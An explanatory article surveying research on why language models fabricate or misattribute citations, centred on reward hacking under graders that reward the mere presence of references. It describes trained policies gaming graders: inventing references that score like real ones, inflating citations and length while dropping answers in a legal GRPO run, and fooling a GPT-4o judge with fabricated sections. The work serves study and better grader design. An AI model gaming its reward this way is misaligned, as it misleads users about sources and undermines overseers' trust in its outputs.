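# Fabricated and misattributed citations when models are graded on having citations

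## What a citation claims and how it can be false

A citation links a statement to a source where a reader can check it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often cite sources, and some of these citations are false because the source either does not exist or does not support the statement. Faulty references predate these models. *GhostCite* (2026) cites early studies of academic publishing that found wrong authors, wrong years and even works that never existed, as well as an estimate that authors copy a substantial share of their references from other papers without opening the original.

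In language models, training may be a further cause of false citations. Developers train a model by scoring its answers and adjusting it towards the answers that score well. Some scoring depends only on whether an answer has citations, how many it has, or whether they follow the right format, and not on what they point to. Under this kind of scoring, called presence grading, a false reference scores as well as a true one. How many errors presence grading causes, and what kind of checking would prevent them, depends on exactly what a citation can get wrong.

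### Existence, support and use

A reader takes a citation at the end of a sentence to mean that the source exists and supports that sentence, not just that it covers the same topic. If the system looked up documents before answering, the reader also assumes the answer is based on the cited document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance".

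In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component selects documents that seem relevant to a question, and the system adds their text to the model's input along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of commercial AI tools for legal research, compares this to an open-book exam. If a user asks what year an obscure court case was decided, a model without retrieval has to rely on what it learned in training and may give a realistic but wrong year. With retrieval, the system first finds the case in a database, and the model can read the year from the record. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, however, so an answer shown with a document did not necessarily come from that document.

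*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) treats a citation as a pair, a statement *s* and a document *a*. It defines the citation as faithful if the system retrieved *a*, *a* supports *s*, and *a* had a causal effect on the model's producing *s*. A real paper that the system never retrieved fails this definition, however well it supports the statement.

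### Four kinds of false citation

A **fabricated citation** refers to a source that does not exist. It seldom looks odd, because each part looks right on its own. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real conferences paired with titles they never published, surnames from the right field recombined into author lists that match no paper, correctly formatted digital identifiers that link to nothing, and titles that nearly paraphrase a real one.

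Which citations count as fabricated is partly a matter of convention. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) places real papers listed under the wrong authors' names between accurate references and pure inventions. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) classifies a reference by the work it identifies. A reference with the wrong year or venue still identifies a real work, so it contains an ordinary error of detail. Naboulsi counts a real title paired with a different real work's authors as fabricated, because nobody wrote the work it describes. One could object that a reader who searches by title will find the paper anyway, and Naboulsi concedes that this part of the scheme is the most open to the charge of being arbitrary. Any count of fabricated citations depends on which of these cases it includes.

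**An unsupporting citation** refers to a real source that does not support the sentence citing it. *Hallucination-Free?* calls such citations "misgrounded" and gives the example of a statement that the United States Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about the police questioning of suspects. The case is real, and the statement was correct when that legal evaluation appeared. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) uses the term "misattribution", even when the statement is true, and *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, uses the label "wrong-paper". *Hallucination-Free?* treats a missing citation as a lesser fault, because a statement without a citation makes no false claim about a source. It also argues that misgrounded citations may be more dangerous than invented cases, because to catch one, a lawyer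 has to open the source, understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the sentence.

**A misplaced citation** supports one claim in the answer but is attached to a different one. It is a kind of unsupporting citation, but it has its own name because the fix is to move it rather than find a better source. Whether a citation is misplaced can depend on how much text its marker covers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) points out that a marker after two statements may apply to both or only to the second.

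**A post-rationalised citation** supports its sentence, but the model did not use the source to produce that sentence. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents gives the answer, Berlin. The model may take the answer from that document and cite it, or it may produce "Berlin" from memory, then find a document with the same answer and cite that. Wallat and colleagues use this example to show that the two outputs are identical. They also call a citation post-rationalised when it points to a page about Berlin's nightlife that merely contains the city's name. That page does not support the sentence, so the citation is better classed as unsupporting, however the model produced it.

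A post-rationalised citation misleads readers who want to know where the answer came from. Calling it false may still seem harsh, since readers who only want to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany lose nothing by it. Wallat and colleagues argue that the problem matters most in law and medicine, where documents are so complex that checking whether they support a claim is difficult and unreliable.

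### One answer, scored three ways

A hypothetical example shows how much the available checks can differ. Someone asks a model why leaves change colour in autumn, and it answers in three sentences with four references.

- Sentence A: "Leaves turn yellow because their chlorophyll breaks down and exposes yellow pigments." It cites reference 1, a chapter in a botany textbook that explains exactly this.
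- Sentence B: "Red pigments are different, because many trees make them fresh in autumn." It cites reference 2, a journal article with a plausible title and plausible authors, which nobody ever wrote.
- Sentence C: "Sugar maples turn earlier in dry years." It cites reference 3, a real article on the colours of sugar maples that contains nothing about drought, and reference 4, a real forestry leaflet on the breakdown of chlorophyll.

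Reference 4 would have done well on sentence A. On sentence C it is misplaced.

| Reference | Cited by | What it is | Counting grader | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Real, supports A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | B | Does not exist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | C | Real and on topic, does not support C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | C | Real, supports A but not C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

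The counting grader awards four points for the four references. An existence check looks up each reference in a catalogue and removes only the invented article. *Hallucination-Free?* points out that a legal tool would pass this check even if it linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. The support check tests whether each source backs the sentence that cites it. Liu and colleagues had people grade this support as full, partial or none. From the grades they computed citation recall, roughly the share of sentences with full support, and citation precision, roughly the share of citations that help to support their sentences.

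Sentence B is true, but reference 2 still gets no credit on the support check, which tests whether the reference supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true. None of the three scores shows whether the model used the textbook chapter. If the model wrote sentence A from memory and added reference 1 afterwards, none of the four references contributed to the answer, but the support check would still give 1 of 4.

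### Policies, graders and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains models by reward. The model being trained is called the **policy**, a rule that determines how likely each possible answer is for a given question. The **grader** is whatever assigns the score. It may be a person, another language model, a program that counts references, or a reward model, which is trained on examples to predict which answers people prefer.

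The developer's goal is usually hard to measure, so the grader measures something easier, called the **proxy reward**. For example, the number of references is a proxy for how well the sources support the answer. **Reward hacking** occurs when a policy scores higher on the proxy while doing worse, or no better, on the goal itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot then earns more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

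Their formal condition concerns a pair of reward functions. Write J₁(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) for what it earns under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The leaf example meets this condition. Suppose policy π′ always gives the answer above, and policy π gives only sentences A and B, each with one real source that supports it. π′ scores higher, four to two, if we count all references, but π scores higher, two to one, if we count only supporting references.

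Two reward functions easily count as hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them never distinguishes between policies. The possibility of hacking a reference counter is therefore no evidence that training with one leads to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in terms closer to what an experimenter can observe, as a policy optimised for the proxy earning less true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. For citations, a natural base policy is the same model before the training in question, so somebody has to measure the quality of its citations before that training as well as after.

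A common way of turning scores into training is **Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same question, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the counting grader scores four answers to the leaf question. One is the answer above. Another has four references that are all real and all support their sentences. The remaining two have no references, and one of them includes an admission that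 it has no source. The scores are 4, 4, 0 and 0, with an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the answer with the invented article as much as the properly sourced one, and makes the candid answer less probable. In its basic form, GRPO also gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so the invented title in reference 2 is reinforced as much as the accurate sentence A.

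An **entailment model**, or NLI model (for natural language inference), judges whether one text implies another. It can replace the human reader in a support check by comparing the sentence with the source text. *OpenScholar* (2024), a system for answering questions from scientific papers, uses one that chooses between "attributable", "contradictory" and "extrapolatory". "Extrapolatory" means that the source neither supports nor contradicts the sentence. Reference 3 should be labeled extrapolatory for sentence C, since the article does not mention drought.

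### Inability and incentive

There are two competing explanations for reference 2. The first is **inability**, meaning that the model could not recall a suitable article and so produced the most plausible substitute. This is easy to do because references have such a rigid format. *GhostCite* notes that a model can imitate the template of authors, title, journal and year without any real publication behind it. If this explanation is right, models should fabricate more when genuine references are harder to produce, and better retrieval and larger models should make fabrication rarer.

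The other explanation is **incentive**, which Naboulsi proposes as a hypothesis to test. During training, people or programs rewarded the model for answers that looked well sourced. An invented reference looks as good as a real one to a grader who does not check it, and checking takes enough work that most training pipelines skip it. Training would then have made the model more likely to invent references, and making the model larger would not by itself undo that.

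Inability and incentive are compatible explanations, and to some extent they explain different things. Inability mainly explains why the reference is false, while incentive helps explain why the model gave one at all, when it could have left sentence B uncited or admitted that it had no source. Naboulsi reads an earlier statistical account of why models make things up, by Kalai and colleagues, as naming both causes without separating them by experiment. The distinction matters for the remedy because better retrieval addresses inability, while a reward for unchecked references calls for a different grader.

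The wording of reference 2 is not enough to determine which explanation is right. Neither explanation requires an intention to deceive. Naboulsi points out that a model might produce such a reference without any internal representation of the difference between real and invented works. Even if fabrication rose after training, a third explanation would be possible, that training made the model more likely to follow instructions in general. Such a model would supply sources when asked and invent them when it had none, even though no grader had rewarded citations as such. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the reward during training, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the rate of invented references changes with it.

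## How graders come to reward the presence of citations

A grader can reward citations merely for being there, even if nobody intended it. A developer may write a program that counts references or a rubric that lists them as part of a good answer. A language model acting as judge may give a higher score to an answer that looks well sourced, and so may the people whose votes train a reward model. The evidence is fairly direct for human votes and mixed for model judges, and for programs and rubrics it comes mostly from analogous cases.

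### Programs that check the format

The simplest grader is a few lines of code. Suppose a developer wants every factual sentence to have a numbered marker and every answer to end with a list of references. A program can find the markers, check that each number matches an entry in the list, and give one point per match. It takes very little compute and always gives the same answer the same score. Like the counting grader in the leaf example, it gives full marks to the invented article.

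Developers have a good reason to like checks of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that policies tend to hack their reward as training continues, and it prioritizes criteria that code can verify to leave less room for exploitation. This helps when the code measures what the developer wants. Code can verify the number of references, but that number is weak evidence that any of them is real. It is unclear how many developers train on such counts.

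### Rubrics that list what to include

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging an answer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied training in which a language model, the verifier, marks each criterion as met or not met. When all the weights are positive, as they were in this study's data, the reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria.

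Suppose a rubric for the leaf question gives 5 points for explaining the loss of chlorophyll, 3 for explaining the red pigments and 2 for "cites at least two sources". An answer that covers the science without any references scores 0.8. The same answer with two invented references scores 1.0, because the verifier is given only the prompt, the answer and the criteria and cannot look the references up. Adding a criterion against invented references would not help much, because the verifier would have to guess which references were invented.

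Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this lopsidedness is typical of rubrics, because it is much easier to list the facts, disclaimers and formatting an answer should have than all the ways it could mislead. They used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward an answer for containing something (presence-based items) made up 90.2% of the total weight. Items that require the judge to verify a claim, or that forbid something (absence-based items), made up 8.6%. The split was less extreme in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

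They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on rubric rewards. The share of presence-based items that its answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers also grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones.

For the medical run with the more accurate of two verifiers, three leading models judged the trained policy's answers against the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

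The presence-based items in this study concerned facts, disclaimers and formatting, not citations. A reward for including references has the same form as a reward for including a disclaimer, so similar behaviour is plausible, but the study did not test for it. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, and they describe the link between presence-based items and falling quality as correlational. The judges that preferred the original model are themselves language models and may have blind spots.

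### Language models as judges

A judge might favour references even when its instructions do not mention them. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six models then commonly used as judges. Each judge compared two answers to a question, then compared them again after another language model had inserted an invented citation into one of them, such as a made-up book with an author, year and page number. The study calls the share of unchanged verdicts the robustness rate. Judges sometimes change their verdicts at random, so the study also repeated comparisons without altering the answers.

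| Judge | Same verdict after a fake citation | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.2% | 90.6% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 92.5% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 77.9% | 90.4% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 79.6% | 88.4% | 8.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | 86.5% | 91.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.6% | 85.6% | 1.0 |

With only 150 samples in the fake-citation test, chance could easily explain GPT-4-Turbo's gap but not ChatGPT's. Fake books and fake quotations changed the verdicts more than fake web addresses did. The main weakness of the robustness rate is that it counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the answer with the fake citation. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which a judge openly favoured an answer for its citations, which were fake, but the rate does not measure how common these cases were.

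Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried to exploit the same bias in *Style Outweighs Substance* and got the opposite result. They used GPT-4o-mini to judge answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark that scores a model by how often the judge prefers its answers to a baseline's. When they appended genuine references on the question's general subject, the score fell by 49%. When they instead chose five to seven references to fit GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text in a standard academic format, it fell by 48%. The judge often called the citations unnecessary.

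The two results are less contradictory than they look. Attaching a single invented source to a claim is a much subtler change than adding a batch of references, and the references in the second experiment were real but not always relevant. Feuer and colleagues tested only one judge and concluded that someone who took more care might still be able to exploit the bias. Training can find a way to do this by trial and error, since it reinforces whichever way of citing scores well. The study also gives a reason not to rely on judges to catch false statements. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by only 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

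No one seems to have directly repeated the fake-citation test on judges in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), Khurana, RN and Kumar gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fabricated ones or none. Citations of either kind raised the rate of hallucination, meaning plausible but false output. Adding fabricated citations to true claims raised it by 3 to 22 percentage points. The models were responding to claims, not scoring answers, so the result makes a bias in current judges more plausible but does not measure it. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models which reason at length before giving a verdict are still open to judging biases, though that finding is not specific to references.

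### Votes for answers with more citations

Many developers train reward models on human preferences, so whatever sways the people judging can become part of the reward. The largest body of evidence on citations comes from *Search Arena* (2025), for which Miroyan, Wu and colleagues ran a public website where people put questions to language models with web search. Two anonymous models answered side by side, and the user could vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. In seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from 11,650 users in 136 countries.

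To find out which features of an answer went with winning, they used Bradley-Terry regression, a standard method for turning the results of pairwise contests into ratings. Every model has a strength *s*, and the chance that A beats B depends on the difference between their strengths. The regression adds a term for a feature of the two answers, such as the number of citations:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + βx)).

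Here *x* is the normalised difference between the two answers on that feature, and β is the coefficient the regression estimates from the votes. A positive β means that, between equally strong models, the answer with more of the feature tends to win.

The coefficient for the number of citations was 0.209, and the one for length was 0.334. Miroyan and colleagues then tested whether it mattered if the cited pages supported the claims. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had a language model label each pair of claim and citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong models, an increase of one unit on the normalised scale for either type raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

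On this evidence, voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as supporting ones. The result for contradicting citations is harder to interpret, because voters may have noticed some of the contradictions, or there may have been too few of these citations to detect an effect. The data do not show that voters punished contradicting citations.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these results are associations and do not prove that adding an irrelevant citation wins votes. Voters liked long answers, which have room for more citations of every kind. The researchers do not report controlling for length when comparing supporting and irrelevant citations, so some of the 0.273 may reflect a preference for length. The "irrelevant" label also covered citations to loosely related pages and citations attached to claims that departed only slightly from the source, which a voter could forgive. The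 source cited also mattered. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited Wikipedia tended to get slightly fewer votes (a coefficient of −0.071), perhaps because its articles were too broad or out of date for the question.

Even so, a reward model can learn to reward irrelevant citations whether or not they caused people's votes. It is trained to predict votes, and in these votes an irrelevant citation predicted success nearly as well as a supporting one. A reward model without access to the cited pages has little way to tell the two apart. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that others could train reward models on their data, potentially in combination with objective measures such as whether citations match claims. Without such measures, the reward model would probably score irrelevant citations nearly as highly as supporting ones.

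### When inventing a citation pays

Checking some of the citations weakens the incentive to invent them, and simple arithmetic shows how much checking it takes. Suppose a citation earns 1 point and leaving a sentence uncited earns 0. The grader checks a random fraction *q* of citations. A fabricated citation that it catches earns nothing and costs *L* points. The expected score from inventing a citation is then

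(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q(1 + L).

This is positive whenever *q* is below 1/(1 + L). With *L* = 2, the threshold is one third. Suppose a policy invents 30 citations and the grader checks a fifth of them. The 24 unchecked citations gain 24 points and the 6 checked ones lose 12, for a net gain of 12. If the grader checks half, the policy gains 15 points and loses 30. Under presence grading, *q* is zero, so every invented citation gets the full point.

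With a heavier penalty, the grader can check fewer citations. At *L* = 9, the threshold falls to one in ten. In practice, though, checks make mistakes in both directions. If a check catches only half of the fabrications it examines, the grader has to check twice as many citations, which means two thirds of them when *L* = 2. If it also mistakes some real references for fabrications, the heavy penalty applies to those too. With *L* = 9 and every citation checked, wrongly flagging one real reference in ten would reduce the expected value of a real citation to zero, and the policy would score just as well without citing.

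The calculation assumes that the only alternative to inventing a source is leaving the sentence uncited. If the policy can easily find a real source, even a little checking makes citing it the better choice, because it earns the point without the risk. The incentive to invent is therefore strongest when the policy has no real source to cite. Inability would produce false references in the same cases.

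Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a related argument about answers in general. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing is always the better strategy on such a test, since even a wild guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in an exam. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit at most.

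Their remedy is to announce a confidence level *t* in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering pays only for a model more than *t* confident of being right. This is the citation arithmetic in another form. The inventor of a reference is betting on escaping the check, which happens with probability 1 − q, and a penalty of 2 corresponds to a *t* of two thirds. (The paper pairs a penalty of 2 with *t* = 0.75, but by its own formula that level calls for a penalty of 3.)

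Grading on the presence of citations encourages guessing even more than the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because an invented reference always scores, whereas a guess at someone's birthday scores only if it is right. Kalai and colleagues also point out that access to a search engine does not remove the incentive, because the grading still rewards a guess whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. Likewise, a model that searches for an article on red leaf pigments and finds nothing still earns a point for naming one.

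They show which behaviour scores best, but not that training produces it. They did not train a model under different scoring rules, and a benchmark shapes a model only to the extent that its developers optimise for it. Finding out whether training has this effect on citations requires experiments, such as those with a preference model that scores surface features and a training run on legal questions.

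### Why a fixed test set can mislead

Before using a grader for training, a careful developer compares its scores with expert opinion on a set of sample answers. A grader that counts references can pass this test because references may well correlate with quality in ordinary answers, since a writer who gives sources has often looked something up.

Suppose the test set has 100 answers, half of them with references. Experts consider 40 of the 50 answers with references good, and 15 of the 50 without. A grader that approves every answer with references and rejects the others agrees with the experts on 40 good answers and 35 bad ones, or 75% of the time, which might seem adequate for such a simple grader.

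Now the developer trains a policy against this grader, and the policy learns to add references to every answer but changes nothing else. The grader approves all 100 new answers, of which 55 are good. Its approval rate has risen from 50% to 100% with no improvement in quality, and its agreement with the experts has dropped to 55%. Rerunning the original test would not reveal this, because the test set still contains the old answers, on which the grader is right 75% of the time.

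Mahmoud and colleagues observed a similar decline in a real training run. They chose their verifiers by comparing them with the three stronger judges on answers the model gave before training. On medical questions, the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of those judges on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. During training, they took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to mark as met and measured the share that all three judges rejected. In the medical run, this share rose from 39% to 65%. The 10.3% and the 39% measure different things, so the evidence of decline is the rise during training. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21% with no upward trend, so a better grader reduced the problem considerably.

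In about a fifth of the wrongly credited cases, the verifier accepted an answer because it was on the right topic, although it did not make the specific point the criterion required. A grader that makes this mistake would also accept the article on sugar maples as support for a sentence about drought.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026), a blog post, describes a more extreme case. In one of 16 GRPO runs, a small model learned to write answers with headings, bullet points and fabricated sections labelled "Key context". The judge, GPT-4o, was given the correct answer for comparison, yet it marked 31.3% of the model's answers to a set of factual questions as correct when only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Five repeats of the grading gave nearly the same result. The case involved formatting rather than citations, and Su never saw the behaviour again after switching to a simpler judge,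 so it shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying such failures more systematically. It builds chosen biases into a judge and tracks how they lead to reward hacking during training. A preference for references would be a natural bias to try. Developers who already have a grader in use can guard against these failures by having experts continue to grade fresh answers from the current policy and open the references as they grade.

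## Evidence that rewarding citations produces fabricated ones

Two studies from 2026 each did half of the experiment needed to show whether rewarding citations makes a model invent them. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on a reward that counts citations but did not look the citations up. Naboulsi checked about 40,000 citations, but they came from models that other organisations had already trained.

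### Rewarding a model for legal style

Sahoo and Shenk used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The instructions told the model to end each response with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored this line, and it ignored whether the answer was right. It was

reward = 1.0 × C + 0.7 × J + 0.3 × L,

where C stands for the number of citations, J for the number of legal terms and L for the length in words. Each is a standard score, meaning the response's own value minus the original model's average, divided by the standard deviation, with a cap of 3 in either direction. For length, the average was 108 words and the cap took effect at about 308, which implies a standard deviation of about 67. Every extra 67 words therefore earned 0.3 points. A response of just "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 even if it was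 correct, while the average response in the second half of training scored about +1.0.

They then tested the model on 320 new questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all responses | 50.0% | 7.2% |
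| Correct, out of responses with an answer line | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The number of citations rose almost elevenfold while response length not quite doubled, so the model cited about six times as often per word. Accuracy collapsed because nearly nine in ten responses no longer had an answer line, and a response without one cannot count as correct. It is unclear whether the model's legal reasoning changed. The 65.7% figure is based on about 35 responses. On a smaller test set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right.

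The answer line may have disappeared because responses hit the length limit before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), in training and in testing. The answer line was supposed to come last, and the average response grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to 250 in the second half. Alternatively, the policy may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to settle it.

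They also offer a proof that never committing to an answer is the best strategy under this reward. The proof assumes that a model can write equally long and citation-heavy text with or without an answer line, in which case a long essay scores the same whether or not it ends in an answer. The proof therefore explains why training would eliminate short answers, but not why it would remove the answer line from long essays.

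### Twelve case names

Sahoo and Shenk examined the responses to the 84 questions. A program extracted 12 case names from the responses given after training, 8 of them distinct, compared with 2 distinct names before training. All 12 passed a test of whether they looked like case names, but the test didn't check whether the cases were real. It required only that each party's name have at least three characters, so any two ordinary surnames with "v." between them would pass.

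One name, *Boxx v. Long*, appeared five times, which suggests a memorised pattern. *Bowers v. Hardy* looks like a garbled form of *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a famous Supreme Court case. However, the program that extracted the names kept only one word per party, which may explain some of the oddities. For example, it extracted *Shoe v. Washington*, most likely from *International Shoe v. Washington*, a real case. Sahoo and Shenk did not check the names against a case database, so their study provides no rate of fabrication before or after training.

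In the conference abstract for the same work, Sahoo and Shenk describe 89.3% of the citations after training as "structurally implausible hallucinations". The full paper does not support this much stronger claim. The number appears to come from a plausibility score that averaged 0.107 per response, since 1 − 0.107 = 0.893. But a response also scores zero if the program found no citation in it. If nine responses cite nothing and the tenth cites one perfectly formed case, the average is 0.1, and the same subtraction would make 90% of the citations implausible even though none were. Sahoo and Shenk warn in the full paper against reading the score as a hallucination rate.

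The citation term in the reward may not have caused the rise in citations. The reward also favored legal terms and length, and a model that writes longer, more lawyerly text may well cite more cases anyway. Sahoo and Shenk trained one model once, with one set of weights, and did not repeat the run without the citation term. The experiment does show how readily GRPO can inflate surface features when nothing in the reward depends on the substance. Accuracy on the smaller test set dropped from at most about one half to one third within the first 45 of 476 training steps.

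### Asking trained models for sources

Naboulsi used 900 questions about American federal case law, scientific papers and medical research. A third of the questions concern well-known works, and another third concern obscure ones with 2 to 49 citations each. The remaining third are unanswerable because the work they call for does not exist. To confirm this, Naboulsi checked each candidate title against four catalogues and rejected any that closely resembled a real one.

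The obscure and unanswerable questions are meant to distinguish fabrication caused by inability from fabrication caused by incentives. A model has little chance of recalling a suitable source for either type, so one that fabricates only out of inability should do so about equally often on both. The honest responses differ, because an obscure question has a source to name, while an unanswerable one requires the model to admit that there is none. Naboulsi expected a model that fabricates because of rewards to treat the two types differently, and predicted that fabrication would increase most steeply on obscure questions as training progressed. Naboulsi publicly registered this prediction and the analysis plan before querying any model.

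The models were twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from successive points in its training. They form three series: Tülu 3 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each series has four stages:

- The base model has learned only to predict text.
- Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers.
- Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to write the better kind.
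- The final stage is the finished model, which for Tülu 3 has also gone through reinforcement learning.

Everything after the base model counts as post-training.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. The first prompt was the question alone. The second added a request for at least two academic citations, with authors, year, title and venue or identifier. The third added that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The fourth didn't mention sources but asked for at least three detailed paragraphs, to check whether models fabricate more just because they write more.

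An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one invented reference, and as honest if it contained no references. Naboulsi reports the results with and without a correction, because a hand check showed that the automatic lookup had accepted many invented references as real. The uncorrected results follow the original plan and generally show lower fabrication rates.

| | Bare question | Asked for citations | Change in points |
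|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base models, uncorrected | 8.7% | 0.7% | −8.0 |
| Post-trained models, uncorrected | 31.7% | 57.2% | +25.5 |

Asking post-trained models for citations more than doubled their rate of fabrication. The effect was similar in law, science and medicine. Since the models did not change between prompts, the request must have caused the difference.

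Length explains only part of the increase in fabrication. When post-trained models had to write three detailed paragraphs, 45.5% of their answers contained an invented reference, compared with 73.8% when they had to cite. These averages use slightly different weights from those in the table. That leaves 28.4 points for the request for citations itself, or 12.6 in the uncorrected version. Naboulsi had not expected this result. A pilot on a closed model had found more fabrication when the model was asked for length than when it was asked for citations, and Naboulsi had committed in advance to treating a clear repeat of that pattern as evidence against the hypothesis.

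The drop in base models mostly reflects a failure to follow the request rather than restraint. These models often cited nothing, which counts as honest. Across all four prompts, the OLMo 2 base model cited a source in only 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the finished version.

### A base model that behaves like a trained one

Naboulsi had registered 23 checkpoints but ran only twelve, and noticed the shortfall after seeing the main results. To partly make up for it, Naboulsi added three more from the original list under a rule fixed before collecting their answers. The effect among post-trained models hardly changed, and asking for citations raised fabrication from 35.2% to 74.9%. But one of the new base models did not fit the pattern.

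| Base model | Bare question | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47.8% | 71.7% |

Qwen2.5 72B, which its developer released as a base model, fabricated about as often as the post-trained models and responded to the request in the same way. Naboulsi does not know why. If the model had no training beyond text prediction, then a model can acquire the whole pattern without anybody rewarding its answers. But the "base" label does not guarantee that it was trained like the other three. Comparing base and post-trained models may therefore not isolate the effect of rewards.

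### The prediction that failed

On obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with an invented reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage of post-training. The registered prediction that fabrication would rise more steeply on obscure questions than on well-known ones failed.

The test compares the odds of fabrication, meaning the probability of a fabricated answer divided by the probability of an honest one. On questions about well-known works, each further stage of training multiplied these odds by 2.41. On obscure questions the multiplier was 1.09 times as large (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21), so it may not have been larger. With twelve checkpoints, the study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size that Naboulsi had registered. With fifteen, that chance rose to 83%, and the multiplier on obscure questions was 0.93 times as large as on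 well-known works (interval 0.86 to 1.01), so if the odds rise faster on obscure questions, the difference is tiny.

This is weak evidence against the incentive explanation. Under presence grading, an invented reference earns the same reward whether or not the model could have named a real one. A model trained that way might learn to cite at every opportunity, which would increase fabrication everywhere. Naboulsi considers such a general habit but gives the idea no weight as evidence, because it interprets a null result after the fact.

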